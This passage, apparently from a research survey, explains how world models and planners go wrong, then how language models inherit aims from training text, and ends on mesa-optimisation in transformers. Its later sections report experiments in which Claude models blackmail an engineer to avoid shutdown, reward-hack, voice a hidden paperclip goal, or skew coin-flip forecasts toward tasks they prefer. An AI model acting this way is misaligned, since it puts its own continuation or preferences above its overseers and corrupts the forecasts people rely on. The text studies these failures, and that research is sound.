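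The errors still follow a pattern that favors some goals over others. Predictors tend to be most reliable about things that people have often done and recorded, so they are most useful for goals that ordinary actions can achieve. An agent with a strange goal may have to try things that nobody has tried, and its predictor will have to guess more often. This can resemble a preference for conventional goals, but the disadvantage should shrink when someone adds data on the strange actions, whereas an aim could persist even with good data. The slant is therefore a practical failure of neutrality. It can still do a great deal of damage when a planner searches for the actions with the best predictions. Training on text raises a separate worry, because the people who wrote it had aims of their own.

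## World models shaped by one task, and planners that exploit their errors

Engineers who combine a world model with a planner usually want the pair to do well at one task, so they have a reason to fit the world model to that task. The model may then be of little use for other goals. Even a model not fitted to any task has errors, and a planner tends to find them because it searches for the most favourable forecasts.

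### Accuracy and usefulness

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn a numerical reward. When the agent has a world model, engineers usually train the model for accuracy but judge the agent by its reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this difference objective mismatch. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily help the agent earn more reward.

A camera pointed at the riverside meadow records mostly grass, and the latch on the sluice gate takes up only a few pixels. A model that forecasts the grass perfectly and gets the latch wrong has a low loss, but a wrapper can't use it to predict whether the gate will open. Such cases seem to be common. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the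 actions an agent chooses with it.

One solution is to train the model only on what the task requires.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact account of what a task requires. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a function *v* gives each state of the world a number for how good it is to be there. The Bellman operator combines them into a new number for each state *s*:

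    (T_π v)(s) = average of [ r + γ × v(s′) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the actions π might choose in *s* and the states they might lead to. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions if they produce the same number for every state and every policy and function in those sets, even if they predict different next states.

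Suppose opening the sluice gate can flood the meadow with fresh water or salt water, or leave it dry. The hay farmer considers both floods equally bad, while the bird reserve now wants only fresh water.

| Outcome | True probability | Model's probability | Value to farmer | Value to reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh flood | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Salt flood | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

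The farmer's expected value is 0.1 under both sets of probabilities, so the model's error doesn't change it. The reserve's true expected value is 0.6, but under the model it is 0.

To be right for the reserve as well, the model would have to give fresh water a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.3 for salt. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true one is left. A model that is right for several functions is also right for every weighted sum of them, so when there are finitely many states and actions, a finite list of sufficiently different goals is enough to identify the true model.

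Engineers may still prefer the narrower model because a network's capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues show that ordinary training for accuracy can miss a model that is exactly right for the task, even when the network could represent it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a model, which predicts value correctly even where it predicts observations incorrectly, a "task-relevant misspecification".

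### How MuZero learns its model

The best-known example is MuZero, a game-playing system that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three networks. The first turns recent board positions or screen images into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a value, such as the likely winner, and a probability for each next move.

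To train MuZero's three networks, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model forward five steps using the recorded actions. At each step it compares the model's outputs with the reward that followed, an estimate of value based on later results, and the moves a search had favoured. It then adjusts all the networks together. The loss has no term for predicting the next image, and the hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game.

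MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn a model in their place. In Go, search with the learned model performed as well as search with a perfect one, even at 10 seconds a move, about 100 times longer than in training. But an agent that cared about something with no bearing on the score, such as the colour of a background, could not rely on MuZero's hidden state to record it.

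Adding a loss term for predicting images may not help much. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which MuZero also learned to predict observations. Its model became slightly more accurate, but its behaviour was much the same.

### Judging other policies and other rewards

MuZero's model can be unreliable even when the goal stays the same. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained agents on three simple games and compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones. Over short horizons, the predictions were very accurate for the agent's own behaviour but worse for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In two of the games, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

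MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves to which its learned policy assigns high probability. When He et al. removed this guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The guidance had kept the search among familiar moves, where the model was more accurate, but an agent with a different goal would often need unfamiliar ones.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test in which the goal does change. An agent learns a world with two exits, one paying 4 and the other 2. The experimenters then cut the first exit's reward to 1, and retrain the agent only in a small zone around that exit, which it can't leave without ending the episode. An agent that plans well with a good model should combine the new reward with what it already knows about the rest of the world, and head for the second exit from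 everywhere outside the zone. MuZero didn't adapt effectively. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, improved the test and found that two other well-known agents with world models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly.

Wan and colleagues think MuZero failed partly because of how it plans. It stores estimates of value and updates them only for situations it visits, so what it learns about the first exit doesn't change its estimates for other situations. But they also found that an old goal can affect the model's forecasts. Suppose a model predicts where the agent will be in two steps, given only its first action. The forecast also depends on the second action, and the model learned what that usually is from an agent heading for the first exit. In a small grid world, an agent with a one-step model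 adapted to the new reward. An otherwise identical agent with a two-step model didn't, though both had learned the original task about equally well.

The two-step forecasts could be perfectly accurate for an agent that still had the old goal, so more data from that agent wouldn't help. A wrapper could avoid the problem by specifying both actions in its query.

### World models trained without a reward

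Another approach is to keep the reward out of the world model's training. The Dreamer family of agents has moved partly in this direction. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer 3, whose world model learns to reconstruct what the agent sees and to predict rewards and whether the episode will continue. Reconstructing images trains the model to encode things that don't affect the reward, but the reward still influences what it encodes. Dreamer 3 did well on more than 150 tasks using the same training settings, but not the same trained model.

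*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) separates the world model from task rewards more strictly. During pretraining, these rewards train a separate reward predictor, and the training program blocks them from changing the world model.

Dreamer 4 learns about the world before it learns about tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its world model trained on 2,500 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, with their keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) add a part that receives the current task and chooses actions. This part has access to the world model's internal values, but the world model has no access to the task. This matters because people who set out to find a diamond find one more often than people who don't, so a world model given the task might learn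 to predict diamonds whenever the task was to find one, whatever the agent did. The separation is incomplete because later training adjusts the shared network using rewards as well as video. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it using only recordings.

Other systems have no reward model. *H-JEPA* (2026) explains that JEPA models predict an internal summary of the next observation instead of its pixels. The user supplies the goal as a picture, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted summary is close to the picture's. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), such a system picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two labs without further training on those tasks. This is close to the wrapper design, because a new picture gives the robot a new goal, at least for goals that someone can photograph.

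There is good evidence that knowledge learned without rewards can transfer to new goals. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, first let a variant of MuZero explore with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, then gave it tasks. It learned the tasks better than comparable agents without a world model, especially when the environment hadn't changed. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, make the reward depend only on explicit symbols within the model's state. Their agent can then adapt to a new reward without more experience, if the same symbols can express it.

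But these models still depend on what their training data cover. *AnyGoal* had already shown that models trained on recordings of one task can plan badly for others. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports that, for one group of robot tasks, a general world model simulated events so poorly that no imagined attempt was realistic.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

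Suppose every available action is truly worth 0, and each predicted value has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The planner takes the action with the highest predicted value.

| Number of actions | Average prediction for the chosen action | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
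| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

The predictor's errors average to zero over all the actions, so it isn't optimistic overall. The planner introduces the bias when it chooses, because a large positive error makes an action look better and the planner is therefore more likely to choose it. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The bias serves no goal and would occur even if the errors were purely random.

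Searching is still worthwhile when actions differ in true value. If the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, the best-looking of 100 actions has, on average, a predicted value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. The agent gets half the predicted value, whereas choosing at random would average 0.

Uneven errors do more damage. Suppose there are 90 familiar actions whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10 unfamiliar ones whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. All 100 are actually worth 0, but the best familiar action appears to be worth about 0.25 and the best unfamiliar one about 1.5. The planner will choose an unfamiliar action more than 99% of the time.

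If no error could exceed *e*, the 2*e* bound would limit the loss no matter how long the planner searched. But normally distributed errors have no maximum, and training and testing usually don't establish a maximum for a real model's errors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some mistakes of this kind are almost unavoidable. If an agent can vary its policy continuously, any model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking must put some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it rates every policy the same. This holds even among policies that are nearly the best available. The theorem doesn't imply that the mistake is large or that a planner will find it, so we need experiments to know how much it matters.

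### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran such experiments on three world models, none of which has a reward model. In one task, an agent must go through a door to reach a target in another room. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan to see whether it really worked.

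With the model DINO-WM, plans succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model's predictions kept improving. By round 30, the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved earlier. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this loss was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

The bad plans were hard to detect. Several standard measures of whether a predicted future looks unusual were little better than guessing at telling failed plans from successful ones. The planner had selected both kinds because their predicted futures looked right. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on the door task but lowered success on two others. In one of these, where a robot arm moves a cube, most failed plans combined ordinary actions in a sequence that the model mispredicted.

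Tian and colleagues had more success with a "round-trip check". They trained a small network to estimate the movement between two successive predicted states. The planner then penalises a plan if its actions don't match that movement. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%, and added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks they tested. They traced the original fault to position labels in the training data that didn't match the images. After they corrected the labels and trained the model further, success rose to 82%, which suggests that this failure of neutrality was a practical one.

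### Uncertainty penalties and their costs

A more general remedy is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models with different random starting points. If their errors are independent, averaging four models halves the typical error, so the best-looking of 100 worthless actions appears to be worth about 1.25 instead of 2.5. Training and running four models takes about four times as much compute. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since the models usually share their data and inductive bias. Four models trained on the same wrong labels could well give the same wrong answer.

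Disagreement within the ensemble can also serve as a measure of uncertainty, which the planner subtracts from the predicted value:

    score = predicted value − λ × uncertainty

The number λ sets how cautious the planner is. MOReL, a method that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* discusses, goes further and treats any step into a highly uncertain situation as an end state from which the agent can't recover. This guards against successes that exist only in the model, but it also rules out real ones that nobody has recorded.

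Some methods instead send the agent towards uncertain situations so that it can learn about them. This would eventually correct many errors, but it requires an environment where mistakes do no serious harm.

Another approach is to train the model and the policy together. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a single objective for both, which pushes the policy away from states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. This addresses objective mismatch directly, but the objective concerns the reward for one task, so the model may again be less useful for other goals.

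### When different goals lead to the same action

Exploited errors don't usually push all agents towards the same outcome. If a predictor overestimates the chance that an action will flood the meadow, that action looks better to the bird reserve and worse to the hay farmer. Both may choose unfamiliar actions, where errors are large, but the reserve will tend to pick an action for which the predicted chance of flooding is too high, and the farmer one for which it is too low.

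Two planners with different goals are more likely to choose the same action when the error concerns something useful for both goals. In one of the failed plans that Tian and colleagues show, the model predicted that the agent would reach its target, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. If a model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, any robot that needs to reach the other side may try it, whatever its task there. If a predictor overrates an investment, the investment could appeal to both the farmer, who wants a new barn, and the reserve, which wants to buy more land. Neither has acquired a new final goal, and accurate data on the investment would remove its appeal.

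Uncertainty penalties can create a common pull of their own. Take the original sluice-gate forecasts again, 0.9 for a flood if the gate is opened and 0.2 if it stays shut, with a reserve that is happy with any flood. Nobody has opened the gate for years, so the uncertainty is 0.5 for opening it and 0.05 for keeping it shut. With λ at 2, the scores are:

| | Open the gate | Keep it shut |
|---|---|---|
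| Reserve | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Farmer | 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |

Both wrappers keep the gate shut. If the predictions were right, the reserve loses 0.7 through caution and the farmer loses nothing. At a high enough λ, every wrapper picks the action with the least uncertainty, regardless of its goal. A few trial openings would reduce the uncertainty and let the reserve act on its own goal, but a planner with this penalty won't choose them.

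## Aims of people and fictional characters carried over from the data

Much of the data about actions comes from people who acted for a reason. Doctors treat patients who need treatment, and farmers open sluice gates when they want water. A predictor trained on such records learns what usually goes with each action, including the circumstances that led people to choose it. A wrapper selects actions by its own criteria, so those circumstances may be missing when it acts.

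### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severe cases and half mild. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. The doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, but they don't write down which cases are severe.

| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
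|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 450 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 900 | 810 |
| All | 1,000 | 545 | 1,000 | 840 |

In the records, 54.5% of treated patients and 84% of untreated patients recover. A predictor that gives these two figures is perfectly accurate as long as doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way. But a wrapper whose goal is recovery would compare the figures and withhold treatment from everyone. Only 60% of patients would then recover, compared with 72.5% if everyone were treated.

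The wrapper's mistake is to condition on treatment when it should intervene. Conditioning means looking only at the cases in which the action happened. Intervening means making the action happen, whatever would normally have led to it, and statisticians mark this with the word "do":

    P(recovery | treated)     = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545
    P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725

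The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are the shares of severe and mild cases among treated patients, and the weights of 0.5 are their shares among all patients. The wrapper formula needs the probability with "do" in it.

The difference between the two probabilities comes from what the doctors were trying to achieve. If they had instead saved the drug for the patients most likely to recover, treating 10% of severe cases and 90% of mild ones, then 90.5% of treated patients and 36% of untreated ones would have recovered. The drug would work no better than before, but a predictor trained on these records would make its benefit look more than four times as large as it is.

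More records of the same kind would only make the misleading figures more precise. If the doctors recorded severity, the wrapper could compare 50% with 30% and 95% with 90%, and would treat everyone. A trial that assigned treatment by coin toss would also give the right answer. The failure of neutrality is therefore a practical one, provided that "unlimited data" includes such trials. It doesn't harm every goal, because a wrapper whose only goal is to keep the drug bill down would withhold treatment whatever the figures were.

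### A model that treats its own choices as evidence

A related problem arises when a model chooses actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of the expert in which the opened box always contains the prize, but the recordings leave out what the expert knew.

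Now the model has to pick a box with no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, because nobody in its data ever opened the wrong box. The true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They distinguish it from the problem of misleading records like the hospital's, though both depend on a hidden reason for the recorded actions.

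The proposed remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. When the model observes the expert acting, it should use Bayes' rule to weight each hypothesis about the prize by how likely the expert would be to act that way if the hypothesis were true. When the model itself acts, it should leave out this weighting and learn only from what happens next.

A model that treats its own actions as an expert's can do lasting damage to its predictions. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and loses. If it treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The loss multiplies these odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third.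 Together, the pull and the loss double the odds in favour of arm 3, whereas counting only the loss would cut them to a third.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 pulls. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it mostly pulled a bad arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three.

Even a dataset with every possible sequence of moves wouldn't fix this problem, because it would still lack the expert's reasons. It helps if an expert can show during training what they would do in the situations the model gets into. The problem is also small when the model's observations soon reveal the hidden facts. Language models are exposed to it because they generate text one token at a time and use their own output as context, in the same form as text from a person. A chatbot that guesses what is on a menu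 may later rely on its guess as if someone had told it.

### Language models and their authors

In text, the hidden reason for the next word is whatever led the author to write it, including what the author knew and wanted. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, compare a language model with a novelist who can write a huge range of characters, an idea they credit to earlier writers. In one of their examples, a pretrained model continues a story about a man whose former colleague wants his recommendation for a job he is after himself. To predict that he will write her a lukewarm reference, the model needs some representation of what he wants.

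We can write this as an average over possible authors:

    P(next words | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next words | author, text)

A good predictor of varied text has to behave roughly as if it had a list of authors, though nobody programs one into the network. The text so far determines how much weight each author gets. If a wrapper describes an action in the text, the description affects those weights too.

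Suppose a wrapper queries a model for the probability that someone will drown if the keeper opens a sluice gate. Someone drowns in 1% of engineers' reports of such openings and in 60% of thrillers. The wrapper's text reads like a report, so the model gives "thriller" a weight of 5%. It predicts a drowning with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 4%. The wrapper then queries the model about opening the gate at midnight, which keepers do ten times as often in thrillers as in reports. The weight on "thriller" rises to about 34%, and the predicted probability of a drowning rises to 21%, although nothing about the river has changed. An agent with an unusual goal would probably have this problem more often, because it would query the model about more actions that are rare outside fiction.

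Treating the action as an intervention would keep the weight on "thriller" at 5%, but the prediction would still be 4% rather than 1%, because the model predicts documents and some documents are fiction. A perfect predictor of text would have the same fault, so any fix has to change what the model predicts. For example, Bengio and colleagues propose separating claims from facts in the data.

The author matters more directly when a wrapper asks for advice, because the model then continues the text with what that author would recommend. Before developers routinely trained models to be assistants, they could get helpful answers by starting the text with several conversations with a helpful assistant. Other openings bring out other characters. When someone began Claude Opus 4's reply with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a standard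 example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's later training rewarded this goal.

Further training can also change which author a model imitates. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models began saying in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm humans. They call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users intend. A programmer who secretly adds security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence of a malicious author. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same code no longer makes the models broadly misaligned. This is good evidence that the models imitate an author inferred from the examples, because only the apparent reason for writing the code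 has changed.

### Text about AI and conduct before further training

An AI asked to act as an AI may draw on whatever its training data contained about AIs, including stories in which they turn on people. This could make misalignment self-fulfilling. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of training data. The models differed only in the text about AI in that data. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the text about AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

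The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, told them that they were AI assistants, and offered two actions in each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any further training:

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
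|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The article questions are more likely to show an effect, because Tice and colleagues generated the synthetic documents from them, nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. They generated none from the textbook questions. The good examples still improved the answers to the textbook questions, while the bad examples made no difference.

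None of these models clearly made a mistake. The scenarios measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and a model trained on thousands of documents about well-behaved assistants should predict good behaviour. But a wrapper that carried out the predicted choices would behave very differently depending on the model it used.

### How much survives further training

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models again on the article questions, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with ordinary text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added good examples. Surprisingly, the model with added bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues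 suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. However, bad examples added only late in pretraining left a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

The models were small, each was trained only once, and answering a two-option question is very different from acting. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a more demanding test from March 2026. OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, about 340 million tokens each. It then trained both copies, and a third that had been trained on neither set, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, but gave them no safety training.

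On the original questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In tests based on more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar scores, and both copies did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tests on agentic tasks, the three models had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

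In a test with a fictional scenario, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this largely to gaps in the models' safety training, which had hardly covered situations where an AI uses tools to act on its own. The models seem to have fallen back on what their pretraining text suggested an AI would do in a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

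Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour. That training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, which may partly explain why the effect lasted longer than in OpenAI's experiment.

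Later training can easily override aims a model learned from earlier data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. A 110-billion-parameter model first read 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, whatever the cost. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But if 164 of the training examples favoured the cheapest crew over the right one under the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking a model about its aims may reveal little about what it will do.

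The method of further training also mattered. With a different model, Baines and colleagues found that reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the further training used example answers, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. They did only one training run for most conditions, and the charter world is much simpler than real use.

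Training on documents has also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or gaming the scoring system, as compatible with good behaviour. The model still became more broadly misaligned as a result of reward hacking. Tice and colleagues' good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment either.

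These results broadly support the view in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that further training will shape an AI's values much more than pretraining text does. The essay cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which training on text saying that Claude often reward hacks made Claude more likely to do so. Further training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. But the blackmail case suggests that pretraining text can still matter where further training gives little guidance. For a wrapper built around a purely pretrained model, the relevant results are those from before further training.

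Further training can also bias a model's forecasts, even of chance events. Marks and colleagues gave models a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. If the coin lands heads, the assistant will solve a probability problem, and if it lands tails, the assistant will help poison a city's water supply. After further training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model behind it typically gave each side about 50%, so it was neutral on this test. Further training made the forecasts worse for any wrapper whose decisions depend on how the coin lands.

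### Modelling an aim and having one

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that a language model can predict a character's scheming without sharing the character's aims, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting anyone dead. The essay considers an ideal predictor whose only goal is to predict the next token accurately. To steer events towards some further goal, the predictor would have to give less accurate probabilities, so it would no longer be ideal. The essay sets aside cases where several different predictions would all be accurate.

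The essay concedes that this doesn't make the output safe. If a predictor writes instructions that would secretly cause a disaster, following them is as dangerous as following the same instructions from an agent that wanted the disaster, because a wrapper acts on the output in either case. If the hay farmer's wrapper prompts the model for a plan and the model continues the text as a keen birdwatcher would, the farmer may well end up with a meadow too wet for hay.

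Where an aim is located still matters in practice. A character's aim depends on the text, so the farmer can change the opening of the query and see whether the plan changes. An aim built into the network by training, perhaps as part of an internal search, could persist whatever the opening. The essay also argues that an ideal predictor has no reason to hide a character's motives, so researchers could in principle find them in its internal values.

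Marks and colleagues are unsure how well the novelist comparison describes models after further training. On one view they discuss, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant character and has no aims itself. On another, the network is an alien agent that plays the character for its own purposes. The coin-flip result is evidence that these models are no longer pure predictors, but it fits both views. The assistant's preferences may have spread to everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired similar preferences of its own.

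The risk to a wrapper also depends on what it asks the predictor for. If the wrapper lists the actions itself and asks only for the probabilities of their outcomes, the author's aims can affect its choice only by distorting those probabilities, which people can often check against what happens. If it asks what to do, the author also determines which options the wrapper considers, and a good plan that the author would never suggest will be missing from the output.

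## Optimisers that form inside a trained predictor

Besides imitating the aims of the people who wrote its data, a network might develop an aim of its own during training. The standard argument for how this could happen comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that lower the loss. If the network it finds also runs this kind of search, that network is an inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.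 The term describes what the network computes and doesn't imply that the network contains a separate agent.

A search can be a compact way to get good results. A network that has to find its way out of one long maze could store every turn, but a general method for finding paths through mazes may take less space, and it also works in other mazes. Training tends to favour compact solutions, so training on a single maze might still produce the general method.

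Hubinger and colleagues add a toy model of when a search pays off. Training has a fixed amount of effort P to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own solution. Without a search, each situation gets P/N. Alternatively, training can spend an amount *f* on building a search that contributes *x* in every situation:

    effort per situation = (P − f) / N + x

If P is 1,000, *f* is 400 and *x* is 20, the search is worth building once there are more than 20 situations:

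| Situations | Without a search | With a search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 + 20 = 26 |

A predictor of general text meets far more than 100 situations. But the model leaves out that real situations have a lot in common, so one stored rule can serve many of them. A search also takes computing time whenever the network runs, and Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on that time to favour stored rules. They suggest that predicting people could favour search instead. People search for ways to get what they want, and a network that can reason about those searches may be able to use the same machinery to run its own.

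The objective of an inner search need not match the training objective, because training selects a network by its outputs. In one example, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp lights ten seconds later. If training rewards light, a network that maximises light and one that maximises button presses behave identically, so training can't select between them. They would behave differently if someone disconnected the lamp.

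Hubinger and colleagues mainly had in mind agents trained by reward, and thought the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous inner optimisers. If we apply their argument to a predictor, the training objective is low loss, and the inner objective could be anything that leads to accurate predictions on the training data.

### What a predictor could be searching for

An inner search competes with a wrapper's goal only when it compares the effects of possible outputs. A network asked about the riverside meadow might compare several explanations of the river-gauge readings and use the one that fits best, or compare ways a flood report could end before predicting the report's next word. Neither of these searches compares effects. But the network might instead compare what people would do after reading each possible forecast, and give the forecast most likely to keep the meadow dry.

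A search over explanations or future text can still make forecasts worse. Suppose the meadow has a 60% chance of flooding, but could flood in 60 different ways, each with a 1% chance. It has a 40% chance of staying dry, which can happen in only one way. A network that looked for the single most likely sequence of events would forecast a dry meadow. This error is bad for the bird reserve, but it comes from a poor method of prediction, and training on similar cases would penalise it.

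### Learning a rule from the sequence so far

The clearest evidence of a search over explanations comes from small transformers. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained them only to predict the next element of synthetic sequences. In the simplest sequences, each observation is a list of numbers, produced by multiplying the previous list by a fixed matrix and adding noise. The network has to infer this rule from its input sequence.

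A sequence of single numbers shows how gradient descent could do this. After reading 1, 2, 4, a predictor assumes that each number is Φ times the previous one, and measures how badly a given Φ fits:

    L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ × 1)² + ½(4 − Φ × 2)²

At Φ = 0 the slope of L is −10, so a step of size 0.1 moves Φ to 1. The next two steps move it to 1.5 and 1.75, and later steps bring it closer to 2. The forecast for the next number, which is 4Φ, goes from 0 to 4, 6 and 7, and approaches 8. The network's trained parameters don't change during these steps. Φ exists only among the temporary values the network calculates while it reads.

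Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out one such step. (Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one position in a sequence use information from others.) Their construction requires neighbouring observations to be stored together, so they checked whether trained networks do this. At the 50th position, a linear probe on the first layer's output could recover the 49th observation almost perfectly. When the observations captured only part of the system behind the sequence, the probe could recover observations back to the 46th, which makes sense because the network then needs more history to work out the rule.

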